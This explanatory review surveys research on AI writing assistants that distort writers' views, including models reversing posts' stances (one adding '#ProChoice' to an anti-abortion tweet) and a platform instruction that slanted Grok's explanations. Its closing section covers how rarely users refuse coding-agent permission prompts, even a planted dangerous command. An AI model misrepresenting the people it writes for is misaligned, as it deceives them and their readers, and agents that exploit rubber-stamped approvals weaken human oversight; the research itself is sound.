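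The margins of error may be too narrow, because about ten readers rated each paragraph and the analysis didn't fully account for the similarity between ratings of the same paragraph. But this is unlikely to matter much for the main results. Suppose we count each of the roughly 4,500 pairs of paragraphs only once, and the difference in extremity within pairs has a standard deviation of 20 points. The standard error of the average difference is then 20 / √4500, or about 0.3 points, which is small compared with the 4.5-point difference.

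A more serious objection is that a writer's own paragraph may misrepresent her view. Suppose she would rate her confidence at 80, readers of her own paragraph put it at 65, and readers of the AI paragraph put it at 75. By the definition above, the AI has distorted her view by 10 points, even though its paragraph gave readers a more accurate impression of it. Many people struggle to put their views into words, so this surely happens sometimes.

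To check this, Röttger and colleagues compared readers' impressions of the writers with the writers' own answers to the same questions. Overall, AI assistance made readers less accurate. This is probably the study's most important check, because without it we could interpret most of the distortions as AI helping people say what they meant. It isn't perfect, since a writer and a stranger may differ on what a confidence of 80 means.

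Writers welcomed some of the distortions. They objected least to seeming clearer and more relevant, and most to seeming more extreme and less open to changing their minds. About 69% objected to AI making them seem more extreme, while 45% objected to seeming more moderate.

So most writers objected in principle to an effect that many of them still accepted. This isn't necessarily inconsistent, since some probably didn't notice that they sounded more extreme, and others may have thought a much more informative paragraph was worth a small exaggeration.

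### Warning the writer and instructing the model

Writers may accept unwelcome distortions because they don't know about them, so a second study tested whether telling them would help. The 669 writers did the same tasks, but about three quarters of them had to acknowledge a pop-up message before editing the AI paragraph and again before choosing between the two paragraphs. One version of the message said that AI makes writing seem clearer and more relevant. Another said that it makes writers seem more extreme and less open to changing their views, and a third mentioned all four effects.

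Writers preferred the AI text even when they knew about the distortions. Warnings also failed to reduce the attitude shift in the 2026 autocomplete experiments, although those warnings were about bias in the assistant rather than how readers would see the writer.

The study was too small to rule out a modest effect. Each group had about 170 writers, who together made around 500 choices. With groups that size, the researchers could expect to detect only changes in preference of roughly nine percentage points or more.

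A warning might also fail to improve edits because a writer who learns that AI tends to make people sound extreme still doesn't know which words in her paragraph have that effect, or whether any do.

In a third study, with 769 writers, the researchers tried to change the drafts instead. They gave the model only the list of reasons, because that condition had the strongest effect on extremity in the main study. Without any remedy, AI made writers seem 7.4 points more extreme.

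One likely cause is that a list of "key reasons" leaves out a person's doubts. A resident who is mildly against closing the street might write "bad for shops" and "deliveries". If the model turns these into 120 words of argument, readers won't be able to tell from the draft that she was nearly undecided.

The simpler of the two remedies was to add 113 words to the model's instructions. These explained that AI assistance makes writers seem more extreme and that most writers dislike this, and told the model not to distort the writer's position. The change didn't clearly reduce the distortion (p = 0.08). The model received only the writer's reasons, which may not have shown how strong her opinion was.

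### Choosing among ten drafts

The other remedy, reranking, worked better. The model produced ten drafts, and the software picked the one it predicted would best match how readers would see the writer's own paragraph.

The predictions came from two reward models, which are models trained to score text. Here the score was the position, from 0 to 100, that readers would think the writer held. The researchers made both models by further training GPT-4.1 on readers' ratings from the main study. One predicted this score for a given paragraph, and the other used a writer's list of reasons to predict it for the paragraph she would write herself.

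The software then compared how far each prediction was from 50, the middle of the scale. To calculate a draft's penalty, it multiplied the difference by 0.688 if the draft seemed more extreme than the writer's own text would, and by 0.448 if it seemed more moderate. These weights are the shares of writers who had objected to each kind of distortion. The software chose the draft with the lowest penalty.

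Suppose the software predicts that readers would place a writer's own paragraph at 70, which is 20 points from the middle. Three of the drafts might compare as follows:

| Draft | Predicted position | Distance from 50 | Difference from the writer's 20 | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 82 | 32 | 12 more extreme | 12 × 0.688 = 8.3 |
| B | 76 | 26 | 6 more extreme | 6 × 0.688 = 4.1 |
| C | 62 | 12 | 8 more moderate | 8 × 0.448 = 3.6 |

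The software would pick draft C, even though draft B is closer to the writer's position, because more people object to seeming too extreme than to seeming too moderate.

The rule ignores which side a draft is on. A draft at 30 is also 20 points from the middle, so it would get a perfect score even though it argues against the writer. This probably happened rarely, if ever, because the model wrote every draft from the writer's own reasons, but a product based on this method should compare the draft's position directly with the writer's.

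The predictions were also rough. On paragraphs kept out of the training data, the first reward model was wrong by about 6 points on average. The second was wrong by about 9, which isn't surprising, because it had to predict how readers would react to a paragraph it hadn't seen. Errors that large mean the software will sometimes pick a worse draft for a particular writer, even if it helps on average.

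On average, reranking reduced the distortion in extremity from 7.4 points to 3.4. But writers liked the results less, preferring the AI paragraph to their own in 48.8% of cases, compared with 58.9% without reranking.

Röttger and colleagues explain this by noting that reranking also weakened distortions that writers liked. The boosts to how confident and how clear writers seemed each fell by about 27%, and the boost to how knowledgeable they seemed fell by about 17%. Readers who found a writer more extreme also tended to find her more confident (a correlation of 0.60) and clearer (0.52), so it is hard to choose drafts for one of these qualities without affecting the others. Of all the qualities they measured, those more closely related to extremity tended to change more.

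This explanation is plausible, but the experiment changed how the drafts were generated as well as how one was selected. For reranking, the researchers asked the model twice for five drafts, using a method meant to make them more varied. Writers may have disliked these drafts for reasons unrelated to the selection. Showing some writers a random draft from the ten would have separated the two effects.

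Either way, if a company adopted this method, its users would prefer the AI's text about 10 percentage points less often. Users can easily notice when a draft sounds less impressive, but the benefit of a more accurate impression goes partly to readers, who don't choose the software. Röttger and colleagues conclude that developers will have little incentive to build more faithful assistants unless someone finds a way around this trade-off.

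### Trust and persuasion

Two further studies tested whether the distortions affect what readers do and believe. Both used 800 paragraphs from the main study, half written by people and half by AI from the same people's lists of reasons. The researchers left out pairs in which the writer had preferred her own paragraph, so the AI paragraphs were ones that people might have used. They picked the 200 pairs in which the human and AI paragraphs had received the most different ratings and the 200 with the most similar ratings.

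In the trust study, 802 readers saw four paragraphs each and got 20 pence per paragraph. They could keep the money or send some of it to the paragraph's author, who would supposedly receive three times the amount and decide how much to return. In fact, the return was fixed at one and a half times the amount sent, so a reader who sent 10 pence would end up with 25. Readers didn't know this, so the amount they sent shows how far they trusted the author.

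Readers trusted writers more when AI had written the paragraph. They thought another participant had written everything, so the study measured the effect of undisclosed AI help. Readers might respond differently to paragraphs labeled as written with AI.

In the persuasion study, 7,996 readers gave their opinion on a proposition, read a paragraph about it, and gave their opinion again. Each reader also read one text on an unrelated subject, such as coral reefs or lighthouses, to measure how much opinions change when people just answer the same questions twice. AI paragraphs persuaded readers more when the AI had distorted more.

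This result may be less worrying than it sounds, because "distortion" here is an average over 20 ratings, including some changes that most people would consider improvements. A draft that turns a vague, badly organized paragraph into a clear and informative one counts as highly distorted. If readers found it more convincing, that may be because it contained better arguments. The study would be more troubling if drafts that only made the writer seem more confident or more extreme also persuaded more people, but comparing the pairs with the greatest and smallest overall differences can't show this.

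Readers' greater trust in the author is harder to defend. A well-written paragraph on vaccination gives readers some reason to take its argument seriously, but it is weak evidence that the author will return money to a stranger, especially if AI wrote the paragraph.

### Why the same tools also produce neutral essays

Abdulhai and colleagues seem to have found the opposite effect on people's positions. In their experiment on money and happiness, neutral essays were nearly 70% more common among heavy AI users than among people who wrote without AI.

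This is a relative increase in a small group. The published test statistics imply only about 26 heavy users. If 40% of the control group's essays were neutral, for example, about 68% of the heavy users' essays would be neutral, a difference of roughly seven essays. Participants also chose how much to use the AI, a weakness described earlier. A language model, GPT-4o, classified each essay as for, against or neutral.

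Even if the result is right, it is compatible with the finding that AI makes writers seem more extreme. The most important difference between the studies is probably how much information the model was given. In the political study, it received the writer's position, reasons or whole paragraph before writing, while in the essay experiment it received only what participants chose to type. One participant asked how money leads to happiness and got a long answer that began by calling the relationship "complex and multifaceted".

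If a resident tells a chatbot that she opposes closing a street and lists her reasons, it will usually write a strong case against the closure. If she only asks whether the town should close the street, it will probably give some points on each side, and she may then submit an essay that is more neutral than her own opinion.

Feedback on a finished draft can have a milder version of this effect. Another participant wrote that "you can clearly see that money is not a necessity for happiness". After a chatbot suggested revisions, this became "money is not strictly necessary for happiness", which is nearly the same claim but more cautious.

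The topics also differ. Even without AI, many people would sensibly answer "it depends" when asked whether money leads to happiness. That answer is less natural when the question is whether the government should make vaccination compulsory, especially from someone who has just rated her agreement at 85.

Finally, the studies measured different things. Röttger and colleagues averaged how far from the middle readers placed each writer, while Abdulhai and colleagues counted essays in the middle. Both numbers can rise in the same group. Suppose ten residents write about the street closure without AI. Readers place eight of them 20 points from the middle of the scale and two of them 10 points from it, an average of 18. With AI, the eight tell the chatbot their view, and readers place them 28 points from the middle. The other two ask it what to think, and readers place them exactly in the middle.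 The average distance rises to 22.4, and the number of texts in the middle rises from zero to two.

An essay can also be neutral and still sound confident, such as one that firmly states that money brings happiness only until it covers a person's basic needs. So the increase in confidence that British readers saw doesn't conflict with the essays' neutrality.

The gun policy experiment by Argyle and colleagues fits the idea that the task matters, since its assistant was instructed to be polite and made messages more hedged. Researchers could test this directly by using one topic, randomizing whether the model is given the writer's opinion before drafting, and having the same readers judge all the texts.

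### Changed meaning or changed style

People who want to keep control of their text often ask AI only to edit it. Abdulhai and colleagues tested this kind of editing on 86 essays about self-driving cars that people had written in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. They asked three models to revise the essays and compared the results with the writers' own revisions.

They report that AI changed the meaning of essays significantly even when it was asked only to correct the grammar. Like Agarwal and colleagues, they represented each essay's meaning as a list of numbers, then measured how far revision moved it. People's own revisions moved essays a little in various directions, while the models' revisions tended to move them further and in the same direction.

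Some of the requests for grammar corrections also included an expert's comments on how to improve the essay. Two of the models moved the essays about three times as far with these comments as without them. Advice on the content gives a model a reason to change it, so the smaller shift without comments is the better guide to what happens when someone asks only for grammar corrections.

The results for "minimal" edits are also less surprising given the instruction, which was to rewrite the essay and keep to a similar word count. Most people wouldn't consider that minimal. These rewrites moved the essays roughly five to nine times as far as the grammar corrections did.

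Grammar edits can do serious harm to an individual essay even when the average shift is small. If a model leaves 85 essays almost unchanged and reverses the conclusion of one, the average will barely move, but that essay will now argue the opposite of what its writer meant. The reversed claim about self-driving cars described earlier is a real example.

The findings in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2026) are more reassuring about meaning but less so about style. The researchers had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and Gemini rewrite online stories, summaries of scientific papers and other texts, with instructions such as fixing the grammar or rephrasing. Most rewrites stayed very close in meaning to the originals, with 87% of similarity scores above 0.95 out of 1.

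However, the texts became more alike in how complex their language was. The variance, which measures how much the texts differed from one another, fell by 21% to 50% in the reported results. The standard deviation, or typical distance from the average, therefore fell by about 11% to 29%. Some texts became more varied instead, such as the scientific summaries that Llama 3 corrected for grammar.

The two teams disagree less than it seems, because neither of their measures cleanly separates meaning from style. The lists of numbers that represent a text also reflect its tone and wording, so an essay's numbers can change even if its claims don't. Two sentences that make opposite claims in nearly the same words can also get a high similarity score. For example, "The benefits outweigh the drawbacks" and "the drawbacks outweigh the benefits" are about the same topic and share every word. So a score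 of 0.95 is good evidence that a rewrite is still about the same things, but weaker evidence that it takes the same side. Many of the texts that Sourati and colleagues used were stories, which don't argue for a side.

Changes in style can also affect what people infer about a writer's politics. Sourati and colleagues trained programs to guess writers' traits from their writing, then tested the programs on AI rewrites of that writing. For political affiliation, accuracy on a scale from 0 to 1 fell from 0.66 to 0.59, where random guessing would score 0.49. After the AI rewrites, the programs more often labelled writers as Democrats, even when the writers were Republicans. They also more often guessed that writers were older and male.

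These programs had learned only from texts that people wrote themselves, so they may have made mistakes with AI's style that a human reader wouldn't. They also weren't very accurate to begin with. But the results fit with British readers' guesses that AI-assisted writers were richer and better educated. A writer who checks only whether a draft says what she meant will miss this kind of change.

### When writers have more to lose

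Participants in these experiments risked nothing by approving a draft that misrepresented them. Röttger and colleagues acknowledge that people might check and edit more carefully when their reputation or job depends on the text.

Abdulhai and colleagues looked for evidence of this in peer reviews for ICLR 2026, a major AI conference. Reviewers had good reasons to be careful, because the conference prohibited them from generating reviews with AI and senior researchers could see their names. Even so, a program that detects AI text classified 21% of the 75,000 reviews as written by AI.

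The researchers compared about 9,000 AI reviews with 9,000 human ones of the same papers. On a scale from 0 to 10, the average score was 4.43 in AI reviews and 4.13 in human reviews. (The abstract describes the difference as a full point, but these averages are 0.3 apart.) About 14% of human reviews and 6% of AI reviews listed unclear writing as one of the paper's main weaknesses. A model can make sense of a badly written paper more easily than a person can, which may be why its reviews mention the problem less often.

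Each paper had one review of each kind, so the difference can't come from AI users reviewing better papers. It could come from the reviewers themselves, since someone who lets AI write a review may have read the paper less closely and be less willing to score it harshly. The detector also can't show how a reviewer used the AI. Some may have formed their own judgment and asked a model to write it up, while others may have submitted whatever it produced. The comparison suggests that people approve AI text that differs from what human reviewers write even when the stakes are professional, but it doesn't show how many would have written something different on their own.

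## From one edited post to public opinion: the 2026 network study

The studies of drafted paragraphs went no further than a reader's impression of one writer. On a social network, readers also write, often with the same tools, so a tilt in one person's post could affect what the next person posts. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) examined whether small tilts can add up this way. They tested how language models edit posts, built a mathematical model of people reading each other's edited posts, and audited a feature on X (formerly Twitter).

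### How nine models edited contested posts

The researchers used two collections of short texts labeled as for or against a topic. One contained tweets on six topics, including feminism, atheism, Donald Trump and Hillary Clinton. The other contained one-sentence arguments on eight topics, such as gun control and the death penalty. Abortion was in both, so there were 13 topics.

Eight of the nine models were open models from Google, Meta, OpenAI, Mistral and Alibaba, which anyone can download. The ninth was OpenAI's newer GPT-5.6-luna. Each model received instructions to make posts clear and concise "while keeping the user's voice and meaning", followed by a request such as "Improve the following post" or "Make the following post more engaging". For the one-sentence arguments, the models were asked to turn the argument into a post, which gives a model more freedom than editing does.

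A program then scored each text's position from 0 (against) to 1 (in favor). Five models turned the text into lists of numbers, and the score was above 0.5 if these were closer to the average for human texts in favor than to the average for human texts against. This method put about 90% of the human arguments and 87% of the tweets on the correct side, but only about 82% of the tweets on feminism. The bias of an edit was the score after editing minus the score before.

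The main analysis left out posts that seemed to switch sides, and it still found that the models tilted texts in similar directions. But the switches give the easiest sense of the size of the problem. This table shows how often they occurred, from the model with the lowest rate to the one with the highest:

| Topic | Posts against that became in favor | Posts in favor that became against |
|---|---|---|
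| Feminism | 17–61% | 0.3–4% |
| Gun control | 15–37% | 0.2–3% |
| Marijuana legalization | 15–33% | 0.8–2% |
| Nuclear energy | 9–29% | 0.2–2% |
| Death penalty | 0.3–2% | 11–23% |
| Atheism | 1–4% | 2–19% |
| Donald Trump | 4–12% | 3–10% |

All nine models switched posts toward gun control and away from the death penalty much more often than the reverse. Eight of them also switched posts away from atheism more often than toward it. The exception, GPT-5.6-luna, switched 1.5% of posts away from atheism and 3.6% toward it. It switched just 19% of the posts against feminism, compared with 61% for Google's Gemma 3 12B, but it still switched 21% of the arguments against gun control.

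Some of these edits are plainly failures. Llama 3.1 8B added the hashtag "#ProChoice" when it rewrote a tweet that called abortion murder. A Mistral model missed the sarcasm in a tweet that called climate change a hoax and turned it into an appeal for climate action.

### Political slant or friendlier tone

Part of the measured tilt may come from tone. Someone who asks a model to improve an angry tweet will probably get a friendlier one. If people who attack feminism on Twitter tend to be ruder than people who defend it, a program that compares a tweet with the average tweet on each side will score a politer attack as closer to a defense.

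The results for the two politicians fit this explanation. In the simulations described below, Gemma's edits shifted opinion in favor of both Clinton and Trump, whereas a simple liberal slant would not have favored Trump. The result for atheism fits too, since tweets in favor of atheism often mock religion and tweets against it often express faith. One person joked that others kept asking if they were going to be a vicar, and that they were scared it might happen. The tweet scored 0.23 on atheism, while Gemma 3 27B's version, which made much the same joke, scored 0.06.

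Tone can't explain a "#ProChoice" hashtag on a tweet that called abortion murder, so at least some of the tilt is a real change in the opinion expressed. The difference between a change in tone and a change in opinion may not matter much to other users. If an edit makes an opponent of feminism sound mild, readers may conclude that fewer people strongly oppose it. Human judges could determine how much the edits change what readers understand, and Tsirtsis and colleagues recommend involving people in future work.

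### How opinions update

The mathematical part builds on a 1990 model by Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen, which researchers have since applied to groups as different as book clubs and the countries negotiating the Paris climate agreement. Each person i has a starting opinion xᵢ(0) between 0 and 1, and a stubbornness λᵢ, which is the weight they keep giving to that starting opinion. The rest of the weight goes to what they hear from others. In each round, the new opinion is

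xᵢ(t+1) = λᵢ xᵢ(0) + (1 − λᵢ) Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ f(xⱼ(t)).

Here Wᵢⱼ is the share of attention that person i gives to person j, and each person's shares add up to 1. Tsirtsis and colleagues added the function f, which turns the opinion someone holds into the one their edited post expresses. If f leaves opinions unchanged, the equation is the same as the 1990 model.

Suppose the resident starts at 0.3 on closing the street, has a stubbornness of 0.5, and pays equal attention to two neighbors whose opinions are 0.5 and 0.7. The neighbors' average opinion is 0.6, so her new opinion is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.45. If an AI tool makes each neighbor's post sound 0.1 more favorable, her new opinion is 0.50 instead.

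To prove general results, the researchers assumed a simple kind of edit:

f(x) = m x + (1 − m) ν.

The number ν is the AI's neutral point, the one opinion it does not change. The tool moves every other opinion toward that point, leaving a fraction m of the original distance. With ν = 0.8 and m = 0.9, a post at 0.4 becomes 0.44 and a post at 0.9 becomes 0.89.

With edits like this, opinions always settle. Each round shrinks the largest remaining distance from the final opinions to at most m(1 − λ) of what it was, where λ is the stubbornness of the least stubborn person. The final opinions x̃ differ from the ones people would have reached without AI, x*, by

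x̃ − x* = (1 − m)(I − mC)⁻¹(I − Λ)[ν1 − Wx*].

The bracket at the end compares the AI's neutral point with the average opinion each person would hear without the AI. The matrix Λ contains each person's stubbornness, and C = (I − Λ)W combines it with who listens to whom. The inverse equals the sum I + mC + (mC)² + …, whose terms are the effects that reach a person directly, through one other person, through two, and so on. If the average opinion each person would hear without the AI is below the neutral point, everyone's opinion moves up.

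The formula becomes much simpler for the average opinion, provided that everyone is equally stubborn and receives as much attention in total as they give. The average then shifts by

(1 − λ) / (λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m)) × the one-off bias,

where the one-off bias is the average change from editing everybody's starting opinion once. Suppose the average starts at 0.4, with the same AI as before and a stubbornness of 0.3. The one-off bias is 0.1 × (0.8 − 0.4) = 0.04. The multiplier is 0.7 / 0.37, or about 1.9, so the average rises by about 0.076. The multiplier is above 1 whenever m(1 − λ) is greater than λ. Stubborn enough populations therefore dampen the bias instead of amplifying it.

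### A simplified example

A simplified example, which is not from the paper, makes it easier to see where the amplification comes from. Suppose everyone gives weight s to other people's messages and 1 − s to their own starting opinion, and the AI tilts every message by the same amount b. In the first round, everyone hears messages that are b too high and moves by sb. In the second round, people's opinions have already moved, and the AI tilts them again. The process stops when the shift d satisfies

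d = s(d + b), which gives d = sb / (1 − s).

With s = 0.8 and b = 0.02, everyone's opinion shifts by 0.016 in the first round and by a total of about 0.029 after the second. The total shift approaches 0.08, four times the tilt in a single message. If the AI edits only a quarter of the messages, the average tilt is 0.005 and the final shift is 0.02.

The result depends heavily on s. At s = 0.5 the final shift is 0.02, the same as the original tilt, and at s = 0.3 it is below 0.01. The shift in the example is also too large, because the example assumes the AI tilts messages by the same amount however far opinion has moved. In the researchers' version, the pull weakens as opinions approach the neutral point. With m = 0.9 and a one-off bias of 0.02, the shift at s = 0.8 is about 0.057.

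### Simulations on a real network

The researchers then ran the model on part of Twitter's real follower network, with about 81,000 users and 1.8 million connections, and on a smaller sample from Facebook and a larger one from Google Plus. They simulated the users' opinions. In the main setup, they gave 40% of users a starting opinion of around 0.75 and the rest one of around 0.25, with an average stubbornness of 0.3. A random group of users passed every post through the AI. The researchers modeled the AI's effect with a smooth curve fitted to Gemma 3 12B's actual edits.

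On abortion, the average opinion stayed on the "against" side when nobody used AI, and became more favorable as the share of AI users grew. Across topics, the more biased the edits were, the more opinion shifted in the same direction. The shift was greatest when the population was almost evenly divided and the AI favored the minority.

The shift in average opinion could be about nine times the one-off bias. This ratio doesn't show how far opinion moved, since it can be large just because the one-off bias is tiny. A ratio of nine also isn't typical. In the simpler formula above, the multiplier is at most (1 − λ)/λ, which is 2.3 for a stubbornness of 0.3. It could reach nine only if people gave at least 90% of the weight to what others post. The simulations don't follow that formula exactly, but they also produced larger shifts when people were less stubborn.

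The results depend on stubbornness more than on almost anything else, but nobody measured it. A value of 0.3 seems low for views on abortion, which many people have held for decades, but it may be reasonable for views on a plan to close a street.

One extension made the model more realistic by letting people use AI less as their opinions became stronger. The average opinion then moved further toward the AI's side than it had without this change, perhaps because the people who kept using the tool were near the middle, where an edit can change a post the most.

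### One instruction on X

The audit of X examined "Explain this post", a button readers can click to get three short points of context from X's AI model, Grok. X had published the instructions it gives Grok, so Tsirtsis and colleagues could recreate the feature. They ran it five times on each of 78 posts about abortion, half of them pro-choice and half pro-life. Another model labeled the resulting 1,170 claims.

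When a post was pro-choice, 35% of Grok's claims supported it and 10% opposed it. When a post was pro-life, most claims supported it and 4% opposed it. The researchers estimate that Grok supported pro-life posts 24 percentage points more often than pro-choice posts, with an uncertainty range of 9 to 38 points.

A claim could be true and still count as taking a side. In the examples given to the labeling model, comparing the risk of dying from an abortion with that of dying from childbirth counted as support for abortion. The audit therefore measured which facts Grok mentioned, and provides little evidence of whether they were accurate.

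X's instructions contained four guidelines, and the researchers removed them one at a time. Only the guideline to "provide truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives if necessary, but remain objective" clearly increased the imbalance. Adding it to the other three raised the gap in support by about 20 points, and without it the gap was not statistically significant. This comparison is stronger evidence than the original gap because it uses the same posts with and without the guideline, so the increase can't be due to pro-life posts being easier to support with facts.

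*AI-powered social media can subtly manipulate opinion at scale, new study finds* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and colleagues, 2026) attributes the imbalance to the guideline's words about mainstream narratives. But the researchers removed the whole guideline, which also contains "based", internet slang for being unapologetic about one's views that is especially common on the right, so either phrase could be responsible. The posts were also from 2016 and covered one topic, and the audit didn't test whether reading Grok's claims changed anyone's mind.

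Instructions can also control the political slant of edited posts. The researchers began Gemma's instructions with one of six sentences, ranging from "You strongly support conservative views" to "You strongly support liberal views", or left the instructions unchanged. The more liberal the sentence, the more the edits favored Clinton and the less they favored Trump. The workshop abstract of *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* calls the biases "easily controllable". That is true for pushing a model toward a side, but in the study of drafted paragraphs, a long instruction not to distort the writer's position didn't clearly work. It may therefore be much easier to make a model favor a side than to stop it from favoring one at all.

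### From the model to a society

Nobody has measured a change in public opinion caused by AI edits. Wachter and colleagues write that AI tools can introduce biases that "spread through online networks and shape public opinion", but the evidence for this spread comes from a simulation. Several things could make the real effect smaller than the simulated one.

Opposing slants may cancel out. In the simplified example, suppose 70% of messages pass through a tool that tilts them by 0.02 and 30% through one that tilts them equally far the other way. The average tilt is 0.008, and the final shift is 0.032 instead of 0.08. If the two tools were equally popular, the average opinion wouldn't move, although the two groups of users might still drift apart if each mostly read its own members' messages.

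So it matters a lot whether today's models lean the same way. The audit is fairly good evidence that many do, at least on some topics. Its models came from American, French and Chinese companies, and they leaned the same way on gun control, feminism and the death penalty. But most of these models are small or fairly old, and the most popular assistants run on larger models. The newest model in the audit tilted less than most of the others and differed from them on atheism.

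There is also evidence that AI tools differ in their political slant. Tsirtsis and colleagues cite work by Buyl and others, which found that models tend to reflect the political views that prevail where their developers are. On abortion, the edits by all nine models switched more posts toward the pro-choice side, but Grok's explanations favored the pro-life side. A platform can evidently give its tool a different slant by changing one line of instructions.

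An AI tool could also slant text toward the middle. Abdulhai and colleagues found that heavy AI users wrote more neutral essays, which corresponds to a neutral point near 0.5 in the mathematical model. Such a tool would make supporters and opponents sound more alike without changing the average in an evenly divided population.

Users can also reject edits, which the simulations mostly ignore because adopters pass everything through the AI. Edits that reverse a post's position should be the easiest to catch. Suppose these reversals account for 0.014 of an average tilt of 0.02, and small changes in emphasis account for the other 0.006. If writers caught every reversal, the final shift in the simplified example would fall from 0.08 to 0.024. Writers in the British study left most AI paragraphs unedited, but those paragraphs usually supported the writer's own position.

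Readers who suspect that a chatbot polished a post may also pay less attention to how enthusiastic it sounds. In the simulations, everyone kept posting on the same subject for 100 rounds, but on real platforms most people rarely post about abortion, and many only read.

Other omissions could make the real effect larger. In the model, AI changes opinions only through what people read, but the 2026 experiments on societal topics found that biased suggestions also shift the writer's own attitude. The model also keeps the network fixed, while in reality AI could change who talks to whom. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation* (2025) argues that AI can bring people with different opinions into contact, which might expose more people to both sides or just spread a shared slant further.

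There is little evidence from outside the laboratory, and most of it concerns conversations with AI. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, accepts that AI can change people's minds but argues that influencing them in the real world may be harder. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025) reports British trials in which people used AI to look up political questions. Telling the AI to be persuasive or flattering made no difference to what they came to believe. But the trials tested beliefs about political facts, and a biased edit can leave the facts unchanged and alter only how many people seem to be on each side.

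A platform could test the model's prediction by switching on an editing tool in randomly chosen communities, then surveying people in those communities and in the rest. It would have to assign whole communities rather than individuals, because people with the tool would otherwise influence people without it. LinkedIn may have missed a chance to run such a test. The researchers cite a 2026 news report that the site dropped its tool for enhancing posts and introduced a proofreader.

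### What EU law covers

Tsirtsis and colleagues argue that tilted edits are legal in the European Union and that the EU's two main laws on the subject are unlikely to prevent harm from them. The University of Oxford's title, *AI tools that can steer public opinion fall outside current regulation*, is firmer than the paper, in which the researchers often conclude only that it is unclear how the law applies. The text of the laws suggests that the regulatory gap is real but narrower than the title implies.

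The AI Act, which regulates AI models and systems, entered into force in August 2024, so the paper is wrong to describe it as not yet in force. Its rules apply in stages, and those for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025.

The researchers are probably right about the Act's rule on elections. It treats AI systems as high-risk if they are "intended to be used for influencing the outcome of an election or referendum" or how people vote. Companies don't build post editors for that purpose. If a platform slanted its instructions to sway voters, the rule might well apply, but someone would have to show what the platform intended.

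They are also right that the disclosure rules offer little protection. Under Article 50(4), organizations that publish AI text to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose that it is AI text. The duty doesn't apply if a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. An organization may therefore be exempt if its employee approves a tilted edit. The Act also doesn't place this duty on people who post for personal reasons.

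A separate rule requires AI providers to mark generated text so that software can detect it. It exempts tools that do standard editing or don't substantially change the meaning of what the user wrote. An edit that reverses someone's opinion does change the meaning, but a mark would show only that AI was involved, not which way it had shifted the opinion in the post.

The paper's argument is weaker on systemic risk. Companies that provide the largest models, generally those trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, must assess and reduce such risks. Tsirtsis and colleagues think tilted edits wouldn't count as a systemic risk. Yet Recital 110, which they quote, mentions "harmful bias and discrimination with risks to individuals, communities or societies", and the Act's definition includes foreseeable negative effects on fundamental rights or on society as a whole. A regulator could argue that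 a tilt affecting millions of posts qualifies. That argument would be hard to win without evidence that the tilt changes opinions, and most of the audited models are probably too small for the rule to cover.

The Digital Services Act requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, including X and LinkedIn, to assess and reduce systemic risks from their services. The researchers doubt that tilted edits count as such a risk, partly because disinformation has to be false or misleading. But Article 34 separately lists actual or foreseeable negative effects on civic discourse and elections, and content doesn't have to be false or illegal to have such effects. So X arguably already has to consider whether "Explain this post" favors one side. The law would not apply when someone polishes a post in a separate chatbot and pastes it into X, because the editing isn't part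 of the platform's service.

Neither law clearly requires a company to test whether its editor biases posts, so the researchers' main complaint stands. They also doubt that the EU will enforce its existing rules, because of political pressure and because platforms have withdrawn from a voluntary commitment to support independent data access. However, one of their own sources reports that the EU fined X €120 million in 2025 for breaching the Digital Services Act. As of early December 2026, nobody seems to have published a reply to their legal argument.

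Article 40 of the same act may be the most useful provision for now. It lets approved researchers request data from large platforms to study systemic risks. If a platform stores both the drafts users submit to its editing tool and the posts they publish, researchers could measure the tilt that remains after people accept, change or reject the edits.

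## Approving an assistant's work without reading it closely

The network simulations assumed that people post whatever an AI tool gives them. Real users can refuse, and some of the best records of how often they do come from coding agents, which are programs that write code and take actions such as running commands or deleting files. A coding agent typically shows a permission prompt before an action that could do harm and waits for the user to allow or refuse it. Unlike an autocomplete suggestion, the prompt doesn't disappear if the user keeps typing.

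### How often developers approve

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of permission prompts, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier Anthropic article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%.

These rates exclude actions that never trigger a prompt. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission prompts, and 62% of users have used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands (typed instructions to the computer). About half of command-line users of Claude Code have written rules that let some shell commands run without approval, and many of these rules are broad enough to allow almost any command.

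Experienced users of AI agents approve actions automatically more often than new users do. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* summarizes an Anthropic study of millions of interactions. New users let Claude Code run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while people with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of work steps compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic's explanation is that new users check each step in advance, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but people who distrust the agent may also stop using it before they reach 750 sessions.

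### Most requests are sound

A 97% approval rate could be about right, rather than careless, if nearly all the requests are reasonable. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from OpenAI's own use of its coding agent, Codex. Out of 10,000 actions, 720 would have needed the user's approval. A second AI model reviewed those 720 and rejected seven.

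If the reviewing model was right every time, a perfectly careful user would have approved 99% of the requests and a user who never looked would have approved 100%, so it is hard to tell them apart by approval rate. The same problem affects the 23% edit rate for AI paragraphs in the British study.

Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents before it starts work, so they don't approve everything. But people often have preferences about how to do a task, and they may reject a plan just to ask for changes. The rejection rate therefore doesn't mean that they should refuse more permission prompts.

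Researchers can tell careful users from careless ones only by including requests they know are bad, like the wrong lines that Clover planted in students' code.

### One dangerous command

Anthropic reports a study in which 1,053 paid testers worked on code in an environment set up for the test. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the ordinary one in a permission prompt. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

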